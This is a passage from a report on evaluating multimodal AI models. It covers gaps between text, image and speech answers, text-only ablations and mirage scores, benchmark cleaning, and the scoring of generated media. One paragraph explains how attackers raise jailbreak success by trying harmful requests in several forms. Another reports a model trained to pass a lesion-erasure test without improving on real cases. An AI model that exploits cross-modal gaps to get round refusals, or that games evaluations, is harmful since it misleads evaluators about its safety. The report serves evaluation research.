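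Cho and Park then shifted the internal state along each set of directions. The largest shifts along the answer directions changed 83% to 100% of the answers. Shifts along the directions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than shifts in random directions. An internal difference can therefore accompany inconsistency without causing it, and this may be true of the distance that van Sprang and colleagues measured.

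Cho and Park also removed the average difference between the audio and image states. This barely affected the classifier, so its ability to detect disagreements did not come from a constant offset between the modalities. But they did not test van Sprang and colleagues' measure directly, and their disagreement directions may partly reflect how hard or ambiguous a question is. It remains unclear why the two answers diverge.

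Sun and colleagues have a simpler explanation for part of the gap, which is that models often write out less of their reasoning when a question comes as an image. Most of the seven models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for text and skipped the intermediate steps. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of arithmetic problems given as text and 30.7% of them given as images. When it first transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a new question, it solved 94.8%, so it could both read the problems and do the arithmetic.

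Small changes to the prompt can also change the result. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the same problems when the instruction was inside the image, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed next to the image.

Sun and colleagues closed the gap in two open models by training them on their own written reasoning, paired with the image version of each question. This suggests that some of the gap arises because models write out less reasoning when a question comes as an image, which developers can correct with training. That cannot fully explain the gap in REST, where every answering prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

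### Do newer models still have the gap?

The models in REST all date from 2025 or earlier, and most were small. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger ones on 1,500 questions, presented first as typed text and then as images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 81.9% to 80.3%. Qwen3.5-122B's fell by 4.1 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.7.

However, the result for GPT-5.2 depends on the test. A third of the VISTA-Bench questions have no picture of their own and come from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. On these, GPT-5.2's score fell from 83.2% with text to 70.2% with images. When Sun and colleagues tested it on MMLU, its score fell only from 92.3% to 90.9%. The teams chose their own questions, image layouts and prompts, and any of these could account for the difference. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a model's score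 on images by subtracting a fixed penalty from its text score.

Sometimes a model scores higher with images than with text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the extracted text and 77.3% with images of the pages. Sun and colleagues think training on many real documents may explain this. Neither study includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, so the size of the gap in the leading models of late 2026 is an open question.

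### Speech against text

The largest reported gaps are between speech and text, but many of them come from comparing different models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written competition maths problems and gave spoken versions to GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model. GPT-5 solved 74.8% and GPT-realtime 6.1%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate the effect of modality. A voice model has to start talking almost at once and cannot take back what it has said, while GPT-5 can work through a problem before answering.

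The same difficulty affects *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which used 278 customer-service tasks such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with realistic audio that included background noise, varied accents and interruptions. With clear audio, the voice agents came close to text models that do not reason before answering, so reasoning probably explains much of GPT-5's lead. The comparison between clear and realistic audio is more reliable because it uses the same models. Accents alone lowered the performance of xAI's agent by 38% relative to clear audio but hardly affected Google's.

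Studies that give one model the same content in both forms find smaller gaps, which vary by task. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni-30B in Persian. The model's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages was 97.8% with text and 92.2% with audio. Its score for picking out names fell much further, from 0.368 to 0.136, because a single misheard syllable can make a name wrong. The exception was poetry, where the model did better with audio.

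*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports lower accuracy with speech than with matching text for all four models tested. But on 2,420 questions where the sound itself could help, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech, partly because of how it formatted its answers.

Performance can also depend on whether the instruction is written or spoken. In *Do What I Say* (2026), some models could do a task in a given language when the instruction was written but struggled when it was spoken.

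Voice models have improved quickly, but a 2024 test found a large gap between text and speech. For *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, turned 1,000 written reasoning questions into audio. GPT-4o scored 92% in text, while its voice version scored 66% when it both listened and spoke. A pipeline that transcribed the questions, gave the text to GPT-4o and converted its answers to speech lost very little accuracy.

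By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Gemini 4 Live at 98.3% on these questions and GPT-Live-1 Astra at 90.1%. On a newer version of the customer-service test, they scored 75.0% and 74.5%. The leaderboard shows that voice models have become much better, but it has no text scores, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between text and speech remains. In the customer-service test, GPT-Live-1's voice model is also instructed to pass reasoning and tool use to another model, so the system is partly a pipeline.

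### Does a 9% failure rate matter?

The difference between text and image results may not matter for many purposes. GPT-5-mini scored 89.3% on REST's general-knowledge questions as text and 87.8% as images. Someone choosing between two models for office work could reasonably ignore a difference of 1.5 points. The 8.7% figure also counts a question as a failure if the model gets any of the three forms wrong, and many users need only one form.

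But similar averages can hide many changed answers. On those general-knowledge questions, GPT-5-mini's CFR was 13.3%. A company that has checked 500 typed answers about its medicines cannot assume that the same answers will be right when customers send photos of the leaflets. Some users may also see more failures than others, and someone whose accent the model handles badly may encounter them on every call.

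Inconsistency matters most when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. Imagine 1,000 harmful requests. The model complies with 10 as text and with 10 different ones as images, so its failure rate is 1% in each form. An attacker who tries both forms succeeds with 20 requests, or 2%. In general, the attacker's success rate is

$$p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}} - p_{\text{both}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of requests that work in both forms. A text test measures only $p_{\text{text}}$. REST consists of exam questions and puzzles, so its failure rates say nothing directly about refusals. But in the UniSAFE tests, GPT-5's rate of harmful text did change with the form of the request.

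Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because a text score is not a safe upper limit on what a model can do. A model that scores just below a danger threshold in text may still exceed it with images, as GPT-5.2's better results with pages from scientific papers suggest.

An evaluator can check for such differences by sending a random sample of requests in both forms, but ruling out rare differences takes a large sample. If no answers differ in $n$ pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 pairs with no differences, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A sample that large requires making most of the images that testing in text was meant to avoid.

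## Do multimodal tests show that a model uses the image?

Suppose a test for image-reading models contains a photo of a bus timetable, the question "When does the last bus leave on a Sunday?" and four possible answers: 07:15, 11:40, 15:05 and 23:20. A model that picks 23:20 gets the point, but most people would pick the same answer without seeing the timetable. A high score on a test full of such questions would be weak evidence that the model can read timetables.

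The usual check is a text-only ablation, in which the evaluator reruns the test without the images and compares the scores. On many well-known tests, models keep most of their score. They may still use the images when they have them, so a high text-only score does not show that a model ignores images.

### Getting the answer without looking

A model can sometimes answer a question about an image from the text alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the wording and the options both favour grey. Other questions require only general knowledge, such as "Which river flows past the tower in this picture of Paris?"

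The answer options can help a model answer correctly without the image, even when the question contains no clue. For *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed require the image, such as "What is the diagnosis?" Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. When they replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%. Its advantage over guessing had depended on the original set of options, perhaps because plausible wrong diagnoses hint at the right one, or because the model had seen those options together in training.

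A model may also have memorised the test, since published questions often end up in training data. This is hard to prove for any single question, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a hint of it. When given no images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two biomedical tests if the prompt named the test.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, measure how much of a result survives without images by dividing one accuracy by the other:

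$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that scores 60% with images and 45% without them gains 15 points from the images and has a mirage score of $45/60 = 0.75$.

The study, published in March 2026, tested four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3) on three general tests and three in medicine and microscopy. The researchers removed the images and video frames but changed nothing else in the prompts. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests near the top.

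The name "mirage" refers to the models' descriptions of images they were never given. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a nonexistent photo, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were 98 people. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average.

However, the mirage score also counts lucky guesses. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that got 80% of them right with the scans and tossed a coin without them would have a mirage score of about 0.63, even if the text gave it no help at all. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the score expected from guessing, $c$, from both accuracies:

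$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{without}} - c}{a_{\text{with}} - c}$$

With four options, $c$ is 25%, and the 0.75 in the example becomes $20/35 \approx 0.57$. For a small open model, the uncorrected ratios on two image tests, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, were almost the same at 0.83 and 0.85. After correction they were 0.27 and 0.66, so most of the score the model kept on BLINK came from lucky guesses.

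The averages also hide differences between models. On MicroVQA, a test of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without images, which gave it a mirage score of 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 correctly without images and did better than GPT-5.1 with them, so its mirage score was lower, at 0.47.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. They used a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of such questions. On ReXVQA questions it had not trained on, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

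The small model's win shows that the questions contain enough regularities for a system that cannot see X-rays to come first. A hospital should therefore not take a top score on this test as evidence that a model can read X-rays. The comparison with the radiologists was not quite fair, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and they had not. Its win also doesn't show that the leading models used the same shortcuts.

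A text-only model can do fairly well even without such practice. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, scored 55.3% and beat two of the five multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on one block of questions, but every finding asked about in that block was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%.

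### Why does a model do worse when told to guess?

To run a text-only ablation, evaluators commonly either remove the image without mentioning it or tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tried both with GPT-5.1 on three tests, and the model scored lower on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test covering 30 academic subjects, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 subjects and the lower score in five.

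They suggest that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text, but when it assumes there is an image, it invents one that fits the question, using patterns learnt from similar questions. This is plausible but unproven. They tested only one model this way and did not examine its internal workings, and the added sentence also asked for reasons, which may have affected the answers. Whatever the explanation, test authors who screen their questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that models can answer without the image.

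Silent removal can also produce misleadingly low scores, because some models notice that the image is missing and refuse to answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without images, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often refused. Most models seem less careful. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports that 28 models pointed out that necessary image evidence was missing in only 9.2% of their 31,248 text-only answers. Still, a low score without images can mean either that the questions need the image or that the model declined to guess, so evaluators should count refusals separately.

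### Keeping only the questions nobody could guess

Test designers have tried for years to remove guessable questions. MMStar drew attention to the problem in 2024, and MMMU-Pro filtered out questions from an older test, MMMU, that text-only models could solve. But the filter was not effective for long. In the Stanford study, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images. Newer models may know more, or may have seen the questions in training.

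Asadi and colleagues therefore propose B-Clean, a procedure that cleans a test again for each group of models being compared. The evaluator first gives every model the whole test without images and removes any question that at least one of them answers correctly. The evaluator can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and then remove any remaining questions that this model answers correctly. All the models then take the remaining test with images.

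For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three tests. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1%. On MicroVQA, 240 remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The models ranked second and third swapped places on two of the three tests.

B-Clean removes too many questions, though, because it also discards those that a model answers correctly by luck. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so if three models guess independently, the chance that all three miss is $(4/5)^3 \approx 51\%$. The procedure would discard about 49% of the questions even if the text gave no clue to the answers, and with ten models it would discard about 89%. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so fewer questions are probably lost to luck, but the number grows with every model in the comparison.

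The remaining questions are also an odd selection, because every model guessed wrong on them. A model that falls back on the text to answer them will usually be wrong again. This would explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. To add a newly released model, the evaluator has to clean the test again.

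### From 23,250 questions to 7,262

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 18 widely used tests in June 2026, with 23,250 questions in total, using three filters in sequence.

| Filter | What it removed | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Questions with an average score without images above 50% (80% for yes-or-no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation | Questions with an average score with images above 90% | 4,954 | 8,831 |
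| Faults | Questions with a wrong answer key, an ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text-only filter, five smaller models from different companies answered each question eight times without its image. It removed 40.7% of the whole collection. The average score without images was 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU.

The saturation filter removes questions that nearly every model gets right, because they no longer help to tell models apart. For this filter, 12 models answered the remaining questions with images, again eight times each. Of the original 23,250 questions, 49.7% (about 11,560) had an average score above 90%. The saturation filter removed only 4,954 of these, so the first filter must have already removed about 6,600, more than half, because they did not need the image.

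Automatic rules first flagged 5,477 questions as possibly faulty, for example because all 12 models had failed them. Five models then judged each flagged question twice, the second time with access to one another's verdicts, and human experts reviewed the questions that at least three of the five had marked as faulty. Faulty questions can make a test look harder than it is. All 12 models had failed 695 questions in the original collection, and 27.8% of these turned out to be faulty.

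Yuan and colleagues then compared the rankings of 27 models on the full collection and on the 7,262 questions they kept. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models, where $d$ is the number of places a model moves,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared changes in published rank add up to 50, so the rank correlation is $1 - 300/19{,}656 \approx 0.98$. The average score fell by 20.3 points, but the order hardly changed.

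The correlation suggests that the old tests can still separate strong models from weak ones, but it is less reassuring for close comparisons. The 27 models range from ones with about 2 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost any sensible test would rank such a wide range in a similar order. The smaller set is also part of the larger one, which raises the correlation. GPT-5 dropped from fifth place to eighth, which would matter to a buyer choosing between it and one of the models that overtook it.

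The high correlation also doesn't prove that the 7,262 questions measure vision. The filter keeps a four-option question that models get right 45% of the time without the image, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Models larger than the five used for the filter might answer more of the questions from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues object to such filters in general because the result depends on which models the researchers choose.

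Test designers can avoid part of the problem by not offering answer options. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 open questions about everyday pictures and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 0.12. Most of the questions it got right without them had only two possible answers. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within a single test in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, where they asked several models about Polish culture. Without images, Qwen3.5-397B got 54.2% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 12.1% of the open ones.

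### Would the model have looked if it could?

A model with a high mirage score can answer without an image, but it doesn't necessarily ignore the image when it has one. Similarly, someone who takes the same bus every Sunday knows when it leaves, but may still check a timetable in front of them and would notice if the time had changed. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images.

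To find out, an evaluator has to change the image so that the right answer changes, while leaving the question as it is. Imagine two copies of the timetable photo that differ only in the last Sunday departure, 23:20 in one and 21:50 in the other. A model that ignores the photo will give the same answer both times, so it can be right about one copy at most. Ye and colleagues count a pair as correct only if both answers are right:

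$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

Here $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly for the first image of pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{j,b}$ is defined the same way for the second image. A model that gives the same answer to a question for both images scores zero, even if that answer is right for one of them.

Small models can do very badly on pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pictures such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right about 138 of the 197 ordinary pictures, but for 131 of those 138 it gave the same answer when shown the edited version.

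Gu and colleagues found a less extreme result for GPT-5. When they replaced the image in each of 40 medical questions with one that matched a different option, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that the model relies on shallow associations, but the result is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. It must have answered correctly with both images in at least $83.3 + 51.7 - 100 = 35\%$ of cases, by the same arithmetic as for two modules in a system, which would be very unlikely if it had ignored the images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may also come from the new images being harder to interpret.

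Lotfinia and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models, and the results often conflicted. They removed the chest X-ray or replaced it with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. The table covers questions the model originally answered correctly.

| Model | Same answer with no X-ray | Changed answer when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed answer when the correct answer was the opposite |
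|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | None (it declined to answer) | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

A model that read the X-rays perfectly would have 0% in the third column and 100% in the last. Qwen3-VL kept almost two thirds of its correct answers without an X-ray, but it was using the images at least in part, because it changed its answer nearly twice as often when the correct answer changed as when it stayed the same. Mistral-Small changed its answer about equally often in both cases, so there is little sign that it was responding to the relevant finding. Gemma refused to answer without an image, so a text-only ablation would make it look fully dependent on the image, but it still gave its old answer 46% of the time when the X-ray showed the opposite.

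When a new version of a model scores higher on an image test, its vision has not necessarily improved. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a plain grey rectangle. When they tested it with the real diagrams, its accuracy had risen by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 23.8 for a model trained on the real diagrams. Without images at test time, neither model had improved much. A text-only ablation would therefore suggest that the model trained on grey rectangles had become better at using diagrams, although it had seen none in training.

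### Erasing the evidence

Swapping the whole image changes many things at once, including the patient. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made a smaller change. They used software to fill in the lesion in 219 medical images so that it blended in with its surroundings, and asked questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" They also made a control version of each image with the same kind of edit elsewhere and the lesion intact, in case models simply reacted to signs of editing. Their main measure compares the two:

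$$\text{evidence sensitivity gap} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

"Denied" means the model said the finding was absent or referred the case to someone else. The gap is 1 if the model denies every erased lesion and no intact one, and 0 if it treats both versions alike.

In November 2026, the researchers tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All were right on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion. When the lesion was gone, they still reported it in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, no model reported a lesion and all asked for a better image. So even a model that never answers without an image may not base its answer on the part of the image that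 matters.

The erasures were imperfect, so the exact rates are uncertain. Two specialists who did not know which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the other 20, the models reported it 43.3% of the time, so leftover traces cannot explain the whole effect. About half of the questions asked only whether there was any abnormality, so a yes could be correct if the image showed a different one. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it in 38% to 54% of the erased images.

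Models can also learn to pass this kind of test without becoming more reliable in ordinary use. Gurram and colleagues trained a small open model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way. After training, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present and reached a gap of 0.76. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view, its gap was 0.24, the same as before training.

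## How are the images, sound and video that a model produces scored?

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) collected safety evaluations of generative models and sorted them by type of output. Text accounted for 75% of the evaluations. By October 2023, the team had found only four evaluations of AI-generated sound and none of AI-generated video.

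Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to mid-December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 evaluations. They still found only four for sound and none for video, although models that produced convincing voices and music already existed. They think text got the most attention because text models spread first, not because anyone had shown that sound and video carry less risk.

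Text is also easier to score. An evaluator can check the answer "23:20" against an answer key, but a generated video of a bus pulling up at a stop has no single correct version, so a person or a model has to judge it.

### More tests for video, few for video with sound

Coverage has improved since 2023, but unevenly. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 earlier safety benchmarks for models that generate media. Four cover images, six cover video and one covers both. None tests video together with its soundtrack, which Gemini Omni Flash produces. The paper's own benchmark does, using 11,024 harmful requests that cover all 11 combinations of two or more input types (text, images, sound and video).

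Broader safety tests have been slower to move beyond text and images. Ghosh and colleagues described the text-only AILuminate benchmark in 2025, when their work on image generation was an internal pilot with 774 prompts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers language, image reading and image generation.

Some newer benchmarks use sound only as an input. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) combines sound and images in its requests but scores the model's written answers. *MCBench* (2026) describes itself as the first comprehensive safety benchmark for models that process images, sound and speech together, although *Omni-SafetyBench* came out the year before.

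Good results on text are weak evidence that a model will do well on its other outputs. In the UniSAFE tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 produced harmful images far more often than harmful text.

### What a transcript leaves out

The easiest way to score sound or pictures is to turn them into text and use an existing text test. Speech recognition can transcribe a recording, and a captioning model can describe an image. An evaluator can first split a video into still images. Both DeepMind surveys recommend this approach as a first step, as long as someone checks the quality and other tests score the output directly.

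The harm in a generated voice message can depend on whose voice it copies as well as on its words. A text filter would find nothing to flag in the transcript "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone. Can you ring me on this number?" But if the recording copies the voice of the recipient's daughter and a stranger sends it, it is the start of a fraud. People are bad at noticing such copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which participants mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

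Transcripts also lose tone of voice, and captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Splitting a video into stills removes the soundtrack and much of the movement.

The conversion can also add errors. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a captioning model that tends to describe people on motorcycles as men. Suppose an image generator draws 50 women and 50 men on motorcycles, and the captioning model describes 20 of the women as men. A bias test based on the captions would count 30 women and 70 men, and the evaluator would blame the generator for a bias that came from the captioning model.

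### 32,592 clips and three experts

People can hear the copied voice and see the woman on the motorcycle, but human rating is slow and expensive. Jiang and colleagues had three experts, each with at least four years in AI safety research, independently rate every clip from four video generators. Playing all 32,592 clips once, at about five seconds each, takes about 45 hours, not counting pauses or replays.

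The experts agreed on 96.3% of the clips. Since most of the clips were harmful, some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two raters agree on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they voted at random but called the same share of clips harmful. Two experts agreed 97.5% of the time. About 75% of all votes were "harmful", so chance agreement would be about $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 63%. That gives a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

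The fairly narrow task probably helped the experts agree. They had a description of the intended harm for each clip and decided whether the clip showed it. Raters asked a vaguer question, such as whether a video is offensive, would probably agree less.

The work also exposes raters to disturbing material. The benchmark covers violence, sexual content and hate, among other things, and 24,636 of the clips received a majority verdict of "harmful". Each expert had to rate all of them. AI companies rarely disclose much about the people who do related work for them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and only about 8% included anything on the labour behind data preparation and content moderation.

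### How often do judge models agree with people?

A judge model can score thousands of outputs without the fatigue or distress that human raters can experience. Jiang and colleagues first tried this approach by taking the majority vote of three judges, one each from the Qwen, Gemini and Doubao families. The judges agreed on only 62.3% of the clips, so at least one was wrong about each of the remaining clips.

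The gap between judges and experts remains after correcting for chance. When three judges split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between two judges was $0.623 + 0.377/3$, or about 75%. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement $P_e$ is at least 50%. The judges' kappa was therefore at most 0.50, and if they called clips harmful as often as the experts did, it was about 0.32.

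When Jiang and colleagues looked at the clips themselves, they found that the judges had missed harm that came from picture and sound together. Rauh and colleagues describe such a case, in which footage of a routine military exercise has a fictional narration about an invasion. The footage is real and the narration could be from a radio play, but together they look like news of a war. Jiang and colleagues based their safety results on the expert ratings instead of the judges' scores.

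There are more precise figures for judges that assess written answers about images. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these judges with human ratings on 14 kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.64 for questions about charts and below 0.1 for two other kinds of task. When Gemini had to pick the better of two answers and people had a clear preference, it agreed with them 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

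GPT-4V, an older model, did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.42 and 71.7% agreement, though Ko and colleagues took these figures from earlier work. Both judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. These results also don't show how well either model would judge a generated picture or recording.

Judges can do much better on a well-defined question. The two-part judge that Peng and colleagues used for unified models differed from human experts on only about 6% of its verdicts. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge against people on the same kind of output and the same question, because good results on other outputs or questions may not carry over.

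Judges are also models, and their developers replace them. Ko and colleagues mention that when another team retested GPT-4V on the same judging tasks, its performance had dropped significantly. Suppose a video model's rate of harmful clips falls from 12% to 8% after an update, but the judge has also changed. The video model may be safer, or the new judge may be more lenient. To find out which, the evaluator has to score the old clips again with the new judge.

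A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem, because the evaluator can keep using the same copy. Ko and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 written judgements of text answers. After training, the model agreed with people on 65.5% of the image-related pairs, up from 42.5% and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate. But a fixed judge also keeps its blind spots. Weidinger and colleagues warn in the 2023 survey that these blind spots can get worse when the judge and the tested model come from the same family, because both may share them.

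### The same model, 88 points apart

The software used to test a model differs by modality. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, drawing on their work at the Korean company NAVER, which was developing a model for text, images, video and sound. Each toolkit needed its own installation and had its own prompts, file formats and scoring code. They say teams often skip a modality when its tests are hard to set up.

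Even measures with the same name can differ. Word error rate, for example, compares a transcript of speech with a reference text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words missing} + \text{words added}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "The last bus leaves at 23:20" and the transcript is "the last bus leaves at twenty-three twenty". A strict program counts "the" and "twenty-three" as replaced words and "twenty" as an added one. That makes three errors against the six words of the reference, an error rate of 50%. A program that ignores capital letters and converts numbers to a common form before scoring gives 0%.

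The NAVER team measured how much such choices matter for image questions. They ran Qwen2.5-Omni-7B through two common toolkits, once with each toolkit's own prompt for the test and once with a general prompt. They scored the answers both with the toolkit's usual rules and with a verifier, a small model that uses the question and the reference answer to decide whether Qwen's answer is right.

| Test | Scored by | LMMs-Eval, own prompt | LMMs-Eval, general prompt | VLMEvalKit, own prompt | VLMEvalKit, general prompt |
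|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (objects in a picture) | Rules | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| | Verifier | 88.4 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| OCRBench (text in a picture) | Rules | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| | Verifier | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| MMStar (general) | Rules | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| | Verifier | 61.5 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 61.5 |

The model may still have been able to recognise objects when it scored zero on POPE. The toolkit's own prompt specifies a fixed form for answers and its scoring rules rely on that form, so a correct answer in a full sentence can count as wrong. Yuan and colleagues also found faulty answer keys in many tests. The verifier removed most of the difference on POPE and OCRBench but almost none of it on MMStar.

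The verifier is itself a judge model and has the usual limits of one. It correctly judged 85.0% of 1,566 answers that people had checked, compared with 90.4% for the best commercial model. It is small enough to run without a graphics processor, and its version changes only when the evaluator chooses.

OmniEvaluator connects existing toolkits through a shared data format. It supports four programs for running models and four collections of tests. Linking each program directly to each collection would take $4 \times 4 = 16$ connections, but the shared format reduces this to $4 + 4 = 8$. A fifth collection would need one new connection instead of four. The system also saves the prompt, settings, model version and test version with every score, so others can repeat the run or find out why two scores differ.

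The published system scores only written answers, and Lee, Park and colleagues leave the scoring of generated images and speech to future work. An error in one of the underlying toolkits still affects the scores, although running the same test through two toolkits can reveal it.

### How long does scoring take?

Scoring takes up part of the time an evaluator has before a release. If an expert needs 30 seconds to watch a clip, compare it with the description and record a verdict, rating all 32,592 clips would take each expert about 272 hours, or 34 eight-hour days.

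A random sample is much faster. Rating 1,000 clips takes just over eight hours and gives the overall rate of harmful clips to within about three percentage points, at 95% confidence. But the rate may depend on which of text, images, sound and video the request combines. Estimating it as precisely for each of the 11 combinations takes 11,000 clips, or about 92 hours per expert, for a single generator.

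People could instead rate only the clips on which the judges disagree. For Jiang and colleagues, that would have been about 12,300 clips, or 102 hours per expert. But all three judges could miss the same combination of picture and sound. They would then agree, and nobody would check the clip.

Faster software shortens the time it takes to run a test, but not the time it takes to rate the outputs. OmniEvaluator ran tests 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast as usual by sharing graphics processors between them, and the average for image tests was about 2.5. If a test of generated images took 2 days to run and 5 days to rate, a 2.5-fold speed-up would shorten the total from 7 days to 5.8.

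Human rating can also start late, because it may need ethical approval, as studies of users do. Weidinger and colleagues explain in their 2024 account of Google DeepMind's methods that the company's teams used automated classifiers designed to imitate human raters during the development of Gemini Ultra, because they had to do so much testing so quickly.

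## How much time do evaluators get before a model is released?

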